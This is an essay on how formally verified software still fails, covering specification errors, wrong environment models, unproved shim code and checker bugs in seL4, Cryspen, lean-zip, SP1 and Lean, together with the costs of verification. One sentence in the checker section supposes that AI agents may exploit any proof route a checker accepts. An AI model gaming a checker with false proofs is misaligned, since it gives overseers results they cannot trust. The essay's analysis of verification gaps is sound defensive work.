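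"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs across three systems. Most were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a proved protocol to the network and the disk.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
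| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

According to the researchers, nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash a server and five could produce wrong results (three could do both). Some were simple. A client's request can arrive in pieces, but Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as the whole request, and it crashed when it tried to interpret only the first piece. Verdi also failed to check for line breaks inside a key. A client could hide a second command after a line break, and from then on the server answered requests for one key with the value of another.

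The two specification bugs were different, because a program could satisfy its specification and still behave in ways its users did not want. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so if the network duplicated a packet, a request to add one to a counter could take effect twice without violating any property the researchers had proved.

None of the 16 bugs were in the proved protocols. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found that even mature ones had many protocol bugs. This comparison is uneven because users had been reporting bugs in the unverified systems for years, while a few researchers had examined the verified prototypes for months. Comparing the proved and unproved parts of each prototype gives better evidence for proof. All the bugs were in the specifications, shim code and auxiliary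 tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines, although the same people searched the proved protocols at least as hard.

The study also gives some support to the worry about the Titanic effect. Requests often arrive in pieces, so ordinary testing should have exposed the crash this caused in Verdi. The researchers' test tool, which focuses on the boundary between proved and unproved code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But people who write research prototypes often test them lightly even without proofs, so the proofs may not explain the lack of testing.

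### Four places where protection fails

The same pattern appears in four cases from 2026. They concern the cryptographic libraries of Cryspen, a company in Paris; lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean; SP1 Hypercube, a virtual processor made by Succinct Labs; and Lean itself. Together with the 2017 study, these cases show that a verified system can still fail in four places: the specification, the model of the system's surroundings, the unproved code next to the proved code, and the checker.

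| Place | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Cryspen's description of an encryption scheme rounds numbers wrongly | None in use, because the code rounds correctly |
| Specification | SP1's theorem about a jump instruction leaves out some valid jumps | SP1 crashes on some valid programs |
| Model | Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network | Clients see old or inconsistent data |
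| Unproved code | A message counter in a Cryspen library returns to zero | An attacker may be able to forge messages |
| Unproved code | Cryspen's fallback code for some processors gets the order of bytes wrong | Users of the messaging app Signal had decryption failures |
| Unproved code | lean-zip's archive reader believes any file size it is given | A tiny file crashes the program |
| Unproved code | Lean's runtime reserves too little memory | A program writes past the end of its memory |
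| Checker | Cryspen's default settings skip slow proofs | A false statement stayed in a library for almost eleven months |
| Checker | Lean's kernel failed to check part of a definition | Lean accepted a false theorem |

### Wrong specifications

Cryspen's library libcrux includes ML-KEM, a standard encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to a few bits and later scales them back up. To scale up a d-bit number y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder, so the program should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by the security firm Symbolic Software, showed that the specification from Cryspen ("CE Labs" in the title) adds 1,664 instead, which is the right number for compression.

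If d and y are both 1, the correct answer is (3,329 + 1) / 2, or 1,665, but the specification gives (3,329 + 1,664) / 2, which rounds down to 2,496. Symbolic Software also found that the specification of encryption leaves out a mathematical transform, so it adds two polynomials in different forms.

In both cases, Cryspen's code is correct but disagrees with the specification. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed, and somebody would probably have noticed the mismatch. But Cryspen had configured its proof tool to accept the relevant claims without checking them.

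A wrong specification is more dangerous when the program has the same mistake, because then the proof succeeds. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the developers of HACL*, an older verified library, found bugs in its specifications twice in nine years and had to change both the code and the proofs.

SP1 shows how a theorem's assumptions can hide a fault. It runs a RISC-V program and produces a cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, so others can trust the result without rerunning the program. Its designers express each instruction as a set of equations. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified 62 instructions in Lean against the official Sail definition of RISC-V.

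One of the 62 was JALR, which adds two numbers and jumps to the resulting address. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to set the last bit of the sum to zero before jumping, so a sum of 1,001 should lead to address 1,000. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that SP1 omitted this step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of four, so it crashed when the sum was 1,001. The theorem about JALR was still true because it assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, and so did not apply to this jump.

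Compilers almost never produce such jumps. The fault could not make SP1 certify a false result, but someone could use it to stop the system from working. An ordinary set of tests for RISC-V processors exposed the fault, and Succinct fixed it in its next release.

One of Gunton's colleagues then had an AI agent list the assumptions and conclusion of every theorem and judge whether they made sense. The agent found that the theorem about another instruction, SLTI, assumed that one number was both 0 and 1, because of a copying mistake. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it proved nothing about SP1. Four theorems about instructions that load two or four bytes from memory had conclusions that described loading only one, and their proofs were unfinished.

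Gunton counts 51 of the 62 instructions as properly proved. Nethermind handled the arithmetic and logic instructions, and 40 of its 41 theorems were sound. Succinct handled the jump and memory instructions itself and properly proved 11 of 21. The gaps were mostly in the evidence rather than the processor. Of the eleven instructions without a proper proof, only JALR failed the RISC-V tests, and SLTI had been correct from the start.

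These mistakes support the part of the 1979 argument that still stands. Lean's proof checking could not show that the theorem about SLTI was worthless, but a careful reading of its assumptions could have. The theorems had been public for months before anyone read them that carefully.

### Wrong models

A verified system can still contain bugs if the model used in the proof describes the program's environment inaccurately. Chapar's designers proved its algorithm correct for a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the servers exchanged updates using UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets.

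Fonseca and colleagues constructed an example in which one client sets a key to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under another key. The network then delivers the "NA" update a second time, and a server reapplies it. A third client now sees "Reply", but when it looks up the first key, it finds "NA". Causal consistency is supposed to prevent this. Lost packets also caused harm, because clients of a server that missed an update might never see it.

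The researchers list these as bugs in the shim layer, because better shim code could have resent lost messages and discarded duplicates. They could equally be called errors in the model of the network. Either way, the remedy is to test whether the real environment behaves as the proof assumes.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes a less visible fault of this sort in Cryspen's work on ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme. Nadim Kobeissi, of Symbolic Software, found that an axiom, a statement the proof tool accepts without proof, described multiplication incorrectly. This undermined proofs about a version of the code for Intel's vector instructions. Kobeissi classes the fault as a specification error, but a false axiom does the same damage as an inaccurate model, because valid reasoning from either can lead to a false conclusion.

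Fetzer's objection applies here, though few of the recorded faults involve a physical machine. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of one field, and an seL4 development board sent interrupts that the model ruled out. Studies may undercount such cases. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded bugs in hardware and operating systems.

### Unproved code next to proved code

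Most of the recorded bugs are in unverified code. Kobeissi lists 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libcrux and hpke-rs, of which nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

One of the nine was in hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to the holder of a public key. It uses a counter to give each message a different number, called a nonce, and the encryption is secure only if no nonce repeats. The counter had 32 bits, so it silently returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages. An attacker who sees two messages with the same nonce may be able to forge others. *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an advisory from RustSec, which tracks vulnerabilities in Rust code, rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. Few applications send 4.3 billion messages without changing keys, so nonces would rarely repeat by accident.

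Another bug did prevent some Signal users from decrypting messages. Some processors lack an instruction that libcrux relies on, so the library includes substitute code for them, and this code put bytes in the wrong order. Bhargavan acknowledges introducing a bug in such substitute code, and explains that the newer processors used for testing never ran that code.

Cryspen and its critics disagree about what these findings mean. In February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software published its first criticisms, Bhargavan wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code of libcrux, and that bugs in verified libraries usually appear in wrappers and other code around the proofs. Symbolic Software replied that the two errors in the ML-KEM specification and a false statement in a proof were three bugs in the verified code. But it also showed that the running code was correct in the first two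 cases, and it reported no wrong output from the third. The findings therefore don't refute Bhargavan's claim about the code, though they do show that some of the code Cryspen listed as verified had not been fully checked.

Neither side is disinterested. Cryspen's business is verified cryptography, while Symbolic Software sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026.

HACL* has a longer record. According to Bhargavan, its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source, supported by another 1,800 lines of unproved C. Apart from the two specification errors, users mostly found bugs in the unproved C, often on kinds of computer the developers had not tested. Bhargavan helped create HACL*, so this is not an independent audit, and he does not say how many bugs there were. But Firefox and Linux include code from the library, which gave many outsiders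 a chance to find an error in the proved part.

It would be useful to know how often comparable unverified libraries fail, but Bhargavan gives no rates. He says that most bugs in libraries such as OpenSSL are memory errors, wrong results or leaks of secrets through timing, and that proof can rule out the first two in verified code. Kobeissi compares Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and finds the same kinds of failure in both, but considerable differences in how the two organisations document what they have proved and whether they run their proofs automatically. This comparison is useful for choosing between verified libraries, but it cannot show whether verification helps.

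The lean-zip library had a more systematic test. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes removing all the theorems and documentation, so that an AI agent would not know the code had a proof, and then asking the agent to attack the code. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 105,823,818 fuzzing tests with tools that detect memory errors. It found two bugs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

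One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. Each archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. If a 156-byte file listed a size of several exabytes, lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. The largest 64-bit value of n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then allowed a program to read far more data into them. This classic security flaw affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

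kirancodes did not report running the same tests on an unverified compression library of similar age, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Older libraries have had years of fuzzing and would not be a fair comparison. The tests also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system prevents in much ordinary Lean code even without theorems about compression. They are therefore better evidence for the language and its proofs together than for the proofs alone.

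### Checkers that fail, and checkers that nobody runs

If a proof assistant accepts a proof of a contradiction, anyone can use that contradiction to prove that any program meets any specification. Proof assistants reduce this risk by accepting a proof only after a small part of the tool, called the kernel, has checked it.

In July 2026 the Lean kernel itself accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Openwall (2026) reports that both the kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. The Lean (2026) release notes explain that the kernel had not fully checked certain nested data types. Nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore reduces the risk of accepting a false proof, but protects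 less against somebody who searches both checkers for weaknesses.

Lean's developers published a fix for a soundness bug in its kernel one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported it, according to the account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Six days earlier, they had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) notes for that version. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to verify Lean's checker in Lean, had exposed an earlier kernel bug. People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog Machine Logic, acknowledges.

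A proof assistant can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean accepting an implausibly short proof because of a bug in a basic function that extracts part of a string.

So far these bugs have mattered more to mathematicians than to people who use verified software, because the published exploits concerned famous conjectures and contradictions rather than programs in use. As with the bugs in Rocq, a user is unlikely to trigger one by accident. AI agents may be more likely to trigger one, because they try many more proofs and may take any route the checker accepts. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "this is going to keep happening".

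Ordinary mistakes in running the checker may be a greater danger than subtle errors in its logic. Two of the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet could make its verification process approve an incorrect program. One occurred when the user had incompatible libraries installed, and the other when the operating system interrupted the tool with a signal.

At Cryspen, the checker never ran on some of the proofs. The false statement in libcrux was that every result of a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fits in a single bit (0 or 1). A developer had apparently copied the statement from the function for 1-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit. The default settings skipped slow proofs, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automatic check in the project that switched them back on. Cryspen's table nevertheless listed the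 file as fully verified. Running every proof automatically and generating the table from the results would fix this with little effort.

### "Verified" as an incomplete description

Alperen Keles thinks the phrase "formally verified software" is part of the problem. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles argues that people should stop using it and instead say which properties of which thing someone has verified.

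Keles thinks the shorter phrase did little harm while proofs were rare. Researchers who called a kernel or compiler verified had usually spent years on it and would have damaged their reputations if the theorem had been trivial, and other experts had reviewed the work. AI has made proofs far more common. Keles guesses that the amount of supposedly verified software has grown a thousandfold, which is too much for experts to review as they did before.

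He also contrasts proofs with bug reports, which describe a single failure that a person can usually reproduce. A theorem covers every case, so one bad definition can make it worthless, and the reader may have to understand thousands of lines to find the mistake. Checking the compiled program instead of the source removes the need to trust the compiler, but the definitions of the processor and the operating system must still be trusted.

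One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. This property is valuable, but a program that stored every file unchanged would also have it. The theorem does not cover archives or running out of memory. Readers told only that lean-zip is "verified" cannot know about these limits, but naming the property the agents proved would at least let them ask about the rest.

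According to Keles, some software cannot be completely specified, even in principle. A database has fairly clear rules, but whether a user interface is good depends on taste and habit. People can still prove individual facts about an interface, such as that a button always responds, but this doesn't prove the whole interface correct.

Bhargavan largely agrees that precision is needed, and says that Cryspen began revising its documentation in February 2026. But better wording will not be enough. Succinct's announcement listed many of its assumptions and named all 62 instructions, yet it was wrong about eleven of them. Gunton recommends that developers state a few theorems about the whole system instead of dozens about its parts, publish everything needed to rerun the proofs, and have both an AI and people who did not write the theorems review them before announcing a result.

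## What the proofs cost and why few projects copied them

The seL4 proof has held up well, but it took about nine times as much work as the kernel itself. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving its C code correct took another 20.5. The table breaks down this work and adds the later proofs, using figures Klein and colleagues published in 2014.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and documentation | 2.0 |
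| C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and language models | 9.0 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement proof, between the two specifications | 8.0 |
| Second refinement proof, down to the C code | 3.0 |
| Fastpath proof | 0.4 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, with the changes it required | 3.4 |
| Check of the compiled code | 2.0 |
| Formal description of how capabilities are shared out, with its proof | 2.0 |

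The total is about 31 person-years. The team tracked its time weekly for the fastpath, the two security proofs and the work on capabilities. The other figures, including the 20.5 person-years, are rough estimates that the team calls conservative.

The second refinement proof took less than half as long as the first, even though it dealt with real C code and the first only compared two specifications. Most of the difference came from invariants, which took up 80% of the effort in the first proof and, thanks to the team's method, didn't have to be proved again for the C code. The integrity proof, which concerns the abstract specification, took 7.4 person-months. The verifiers estimate that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

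### Eleven, twenty or twenty-five person-years

People quote three totals for the correctness proof. The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, and adding the reusable tools brings the total to 20. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the third total, 25, which includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* also gives 25, but for design, documentation, implementation and verification. The two descriptions are compatible, because building the kernel and proving it correct took 22.7 person-years, which leaves about two for discarded work.

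In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser prefers to put seL4's proof at 11 person-years and 165,000 lines, rather than the 20 person-years and 200,000 lines that other researchers cite. He leaves out the work on tools, because they are reusable, and the lines that software generated. His figures suit a team that can use the same tools. A team that works in another programming language or proof assistant may have to build its own, so 20 person-years is a better guide for that team.

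### The price of a line

Klein and colleagues report that building seL4 and proving its C code correct cost $362 a line. They estimate that a similar kernel would now take 8 person-years, 2 to build and 6 to prove, or $127 a line. They compare seL4's cost with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Their 2009 paper mistakenly gave that figure as $10,000. Even the highest level does not require a formal proof that the code matches the design, so seL4 seems to offer more assurance for about a third of the cost.

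Klein himself called an earlier version of this comparison "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security rather than full correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. But he argued that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. A company with a proof would still have to pay for the other parts.

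The $362 also excludes the security proofs, the check of the compiled code and all later maintenance. At the same cost per person-year, the full 31 person-years come to about $490 a line. That rate is uncertain. Klein's earlier paper gave $700 a line for 25 person-years, which implies that a person-year cost about 75% more than in the 2014 accounts. At the higher rate, 31 person-years come to almost $870 a line, not far below the rule of thumb. The proof may still have been good value, but whether it cost a third as much as conventional certification depends on which work and wages one counts.

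Most software never goes through such certification, so the comparison with ordinary development matters more. The team has given three estimates of the difference. The 2014 article says that verified software costs about twice as much as ordinary software. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) says two to three times as much as good embedded software, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) says five times. The lowest figure probably describes a repeat and the highest a first attempt. SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from the number of lines of code, gives 4 person-years for ordinary development of seL4. The team expects a repeat to take 8 person-years, twice that estimate, and spent 22.7 on the first attempt, more than five times the estimate.

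The lower figure is therefore a forecast by the people who did the original work and were best placed to repeat it. Klein's version is 8 to 10 person-years, assuming the same team.

### Why cost grows faster than code

People wrote about 19 lines of proof for each line of C in seL4. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless because it ignores how much the proof establishes. If he is right, we can't use it to conclude that a program ten times as long would need ten times as much proof.

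He gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order and have the right length. A function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would satisfy it. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input excludes that function, but one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 still passes. A full specification must also say that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. The same correct sorting function satisfies all three specifications, but proving that it does takes more work for each stronger one.

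Invariants make the problem worse because every operation must preserve every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 20 invariants needs 200 small proofs. If a kernel twice the size has 20 operations and 40 invariants, it needs 800, which is four times the work.

Dividing a program into independent parts can avoid much of this work. If the work grows with the square of the specification's size, a part with a quarter of the specification takes a sixteenth of the work, and four such parts take a quarter. Verifiers must also prove that the parts work together, which reduces the saving. Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 this way, because a microkernel is what remains after its designers have removed the easy parts, and in seL4 almost all of what remains is interconnected. Klein expects application programs to be easier to divide because they are usually more modular.

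Researchers have used seL4's records to test whether cost grows this way. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the sizes of the specification and the code for each operation that the kernel offers to programs, and found that they rise together. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, studied nine projects connected with seL4 and found that effort rises linearly with the number of lines of proof. These studies left open how the length of a proof depends on what is being proved.

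*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate statements that make up a large proof, from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other projects. The researchers measured the size of a statement by counting all the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, and the size of its proof by counting every line needed to establish it, including the proofs of other lemmas it uses. In each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size.

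The data fit this pattern much better in some projects than in others. Matichuk (2018) reports in *Automation for Proof Engineering* that statement size accounted for 15–85% of the variation in proof size, depending on the project. Many statements mention definitions that their proofs never use, and when the researchers ignored those definitions, the range rose to 73–94%. But nobody can be sure which definitions a proof will use until it is written, so the better fit is less useful for predicting effort. The lemmas are also not independent observations, because many share parts of the same proofs.

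In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues applied the same measure to a public collection of Isabelle proofs. The quadratic pattern fitted well in only about 50 of 215 articles. Most of the best fits were in articles on software verification, which supports the idea that invariants cause the pattern. Even among these, the steepest curve rose about 300 times as fast as the shallowest. The size of a specification is therefore not enough to predict what its proof will cost.

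Heiser's figures for three verified systems show the same difficulty. CertiKOS is a kernel that supports concurrency, and SeKVM is the Linux hypervisor with a small verified core. Sizes are in thousands of lines.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 7 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 8 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 48 |

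The last column would be constant if proof size grew with the square of specification size at the same rate in every system. seL4 and SeKVM have similar values, although seL4 has three times as much proof per line of code. CertiKOS needed about six times more proof than it would have needed at either system's rate. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, and Heiser has an interest in a measure that makes his own group's work look efficient.

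The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* nonetheless uses the quadratic rule to estimate the effort needed to verify larger programs. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, then 100,000 lines take 2,000. Linux has about 40 million lines, and even starting from the hoped-for 8 person-years for seL4, the rule gives 128 million person-years. This estimate is unrealistic because it treats Linux as one enormous microkernel in which everything depends on everything else. But if effort rose only in proportion to the amount of code, Linux would still take 32,000 person-years.

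### Paying again for every change

A proof applies to one version of a program, so developers who change the program must also repair the proof. The seL4 team has a system that rechecks every proof after each change and shows which parts no longer work, but people have to fix those parts. Klein and colleagues could not quantify maintenance in general, but they describe several changes.

| Change to seL4 | Effect on the rest of the kernel | Work to reprove |
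|---|---|---|
| Small optimisation | Almost none | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines several existing ones | Little | Under 0.25 person-months |
| New method of scheduling | Affects nearly every use of the scheduler and adds a global invariant | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Break many existing invariants | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Add many invariants that every operation must preserve | 1.5–2 person-years |

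The optimisation and the new system call each took about a day to write. Redoing the proof for changes like these adds days, but the proof sometimes helps. In one case, the verifiers knew enough from their existing invariants to shorten a 20-line optimisation to one line.

Reply capabilities were much harder to verify, although they affected less than 5% of the code. When a program receives a request, the kernel gives it a capability to send one reply, and deletes the capability after the program uses it. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it also did so while delivering messages, so the verifiers had to prove that those conditions held in many new places. Some of the conditions did not hold, so the verifiers had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Verifying the change took 17% as much effort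 as the original proof.

The last change in the table was far larger, altering 12% of the Haskell prototype and adding another 37%, but it required only 32% as much proof work as the team had already done. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to the proof work required. To estimate that work, a developer needs to know how many invariants the change will disturb, and may not find out until the proof fails.

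The effort of verification also affects what the developers release. They try new ideas in an experimental version and add them to the verified kernel only after talking to the verifiers. In 2014, Klein and colleagues reported that the kernel had a faster way to find the most urgent thread that nobody had yet proved correct, though they expected the proof to be straightforward. Nobody has measured how much of the maintenance effort the team recovers by having fewer bugs to fix.

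### When a proof pays for itself

A proof is worth its price if it costs less than the losses it prevents:

cost of the proof and its upkeep < expected number of failures prevented × average cost of a failure

Only failures that cheaper methods would have missed count toward a proof's benefit. If another month of testing would have caught the same bug, the proof saved no more than the cost of that month.

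The following figures are invented. They describe two 10,000-line components, one in a company's room-booking system and the other in a medical pump that delivers drugs. The two proofs cost the same, and both products stay in use for ten years.

| | Room booking | Medical pump |
|---|---|---|
| First proof | $1 million | $1 million |
| Upkeep for ten years | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected failures prevented | 40 | 0.2 |
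| Cost of each failure | $10,000 | $50 million |
| Expected losses prevented | $400,000 | $10 million |
| Net result | $1.6 million lost | $8 million gained |

The booking system fails four times a year, but each failure only takes up some staff time. The pump has a one-in-five chance of a single serious failure in ten years, which would injure patients and force a recall. The proof of the pump would break even if that chance were only 4%, but the proof of the booking system would have to be 80% cheaper to break even.

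The result changes if hospitals and patients bear 90% of the loss. The proof then saves the pump's maker an expected $1 million but costs it $2 million, so the maker has no financial reason to pay for it. Yet the proof would leave the maker, hospitals and patients together $8 million better off.

In practice, a company can seldom say in advance how many failures a proof would prevent, and the studies of proof size show that it cannot say much about the cost either. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues point out that any project leader must be able to answer the question "How much and how long?" Without a price or a delivery date, a manager may refuse a proof that would have paid for itself.

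Companies do use formal tools when failures are obviously expensive. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice A Travel Guide*, attribute Facebook's use of its Infer tool to the huge economic cost of failures in apps with over a billion users. Infer looks for memory errors and other common bugs but does not prove that a program is correct, so using it takes much less work than a full proof.

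### Obstacles other than price

*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) says that fully verified projects are still rare in industry and that companies often lack the tools and methods to produce proofs on a large scale. Klein thought in 2016 that verification was still too expensive, but that it only needed to become cheaper and "everything else follows". Cheaper proofs would reduce some of the other obstacles, but probably not all.

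Few people are trained to verify software. Kleppmann's figure of a few hundred experts is a guess, but Blanchette and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed to the archive of Isabelle proofs in its first eleven years and found 158 people, five of whom had written a third of it. The total number of experts was certainly higher, because the archive covers only one proof assistant and leaves out many of its users. Still, a company that wanted to verify a large program in 2015 would have had few people to hire. The high price of verification may partly explain the shortage, since students have little reason to spend years learning a skill that few employers will pay for.

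Unclear requirements are a serious obstacle to verifying some programs and a minor one for others, and making proofs easier would not solve this. The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification in about 4 person-months, a tiny part of the total, but it was also designing the kernel and could decide what the kernel should do. Verifying an old program requires first finding out what it is supposed to do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, a language that many banks and governments still use. Each vendor added its own extensions, and when researchers tried to define the language mathematically in the 1990s, they covered only 40% of it. For a web browser, it is hard to list every behaviour that users want, even with the source code and the original developers at hand.

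The seL4 team's own records provide better evidence that changing products are hard to verify. A supplier of emergency generators may keep the same software for years and can spread the cost of a proof over that time. A company that changes its product every week would have to repair the proof every week, and a single change like adding reply capabilities could take a specialist a year. But most changes to most programs are probably smaller than that, and the team found that small changes took little work to reprove.

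A finished proof also does not guarantee users. Researchers spent about ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but far more people use OpenSSL, which is unverified. Programs call the two libraries in different ways, so developers would have to rewrite part of their software to switch. That work kept most users away, even though the proof was already done.

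Kleppmann's point that vendors often do not pay for their software's failures is the most plausible of these explanations, but the evidence for it is thin. Open-source software has a related problem, because everyone who uses a library such as OpenSSL would benefit from a proof, but its maintainers would have to do most of the work. Both arguments make economic sense, but neither comes with a measurement of how many more proofs companies would buy if they had to pay for every failure.

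There is some evidence that a weak incentive to prevent failures is not the main obstacle. A trading firm loses its own money when its software fails, yet Jane Street had no interest in formal methods for 25 years. Kleppmann says that engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft also rarely use them, though failures there can kill people and ruin a manufacturer. For firms like these, the cost of writing and maintaining proofs may have been enough to rule them out.

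## Where verified code reached wide use

Firefox and Chrome both contain cryptographic routines that researchers proved correct, and since 2024 Amazon has used a verified engine to decide which requests to its cloud services to allow. These programs reached wide use despite the cost of verification, so either they cost less to verify than most software or someone had a stronger reason to pay for it.

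### Arithmetic with very rare bugs

When a browser connects to a secure website, they often agree on a secret key using an elliptic curve called Curve25519. Its arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Division is slow, so programs use a shortcut. The same shortcut works for smaller numbers such as 97, which is 100 − 3. Dividing 100 by 97 leaves 3, so 12 × 100 + 34, or 1,234, has the same remainder as 12 × 3 + 34, or 70. For Curve25519, a program multiplies the part of a number above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and adds the result to those lowest bits.

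On a 32-bit processor, programs typically split each number into ten pieces of 25 or 26 bits. The spare bits let the program delay carrying from one piece to the next. If it delays too long, a piece overflows, but perhaps only when several pieces are almost full, which random tests rarely produce. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, by Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, quotes messages about a bug of this kind in OpenSSL's code for another curve, P-256. Comments in the code wrongly said that certain steps could not overflow, and the first fix was also wrong.

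Programmers used to write cryptographic arithmetic by hand for each prime and word size. Erbsen and his colleagues at MIT built Fiat-Crypto, which generates the code and a Rocq proof that the code gives the right answer for every permitted input. Users still have to trust the C compiler and a small program that prints the result as C.

Google added the generated code to BoringSSL, its version of OpenSSL, which Chrome and Android use. The record of that change, BoringSSL's *curve25519*, includes benchmarks of the old and new code on a 32-bit build. In two of the three runs, computing a shared key was as fast as before and checking a signature was about 4% slower. In the third run, one operation was 23% slower, possibly because the rented cloud machine was busy. Erbsen seems to have run the benchmarks himself, since his user name appears in the log, but a Google engineer reviewed and accepted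 the change.

### How HACL* becomes machine code

HACL* covers whole cryptographic algorithms, including encryption, hashing and signatures. Its developers write each one in Low*, a restricted part of the verification language F* that resembles C, and prove that it matches a specification taken from the published standard. They also prove that the code never reads outside its arrays, and that secret data never affects which branch the program takes or which memory address it uses. Without that last property, an attacker might learn a key by timing the program.

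The KaRaMeL compiler then deletes the specifications and proofs, which have no effect when the program runs, and translates the rest into readable C. An ordinary compiler such as GCC turns the C into machine code. The machine code can be fast because the developers prove properties of efficient, low-level code from the start, and because GCC can optimise the C like any other.

The compiler used in that last step is unverified, and the code's speed depends on it. *The Last Mile* (2019), by researchers developing a rival method, reports that the C code from HACL* and Fiat-Crypto can match the fastest unverified C when compiled this way. Hand-written assembly was still faster. According to the abstract of *HACL*, HACL*'s developers found their code between 1.1 and 5.7 times slower than the fastest assembly.

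By 2026 the source of the HACL* library had grown to 245,000 lines of F*, according to Bhargavan. Firefox, Linux and Python have all adopted some of its code. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, uses HACL* for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages, when OpenSSL's version is missing or switched off.

### Amazon's verified assembly

Amazon wanted the speed of hand-written assembly for s2n-bignum, its library for arithmetic on very large numbers, so its engineers prove properties of the machine code directly. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* gives the specification of a function that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. In outline, if x and y point to the numbers a and b when the function starts, then z points to a × b when it finishes, and nothing else in memory has changed. This is a Hoare triple with an extra condition on what may change.

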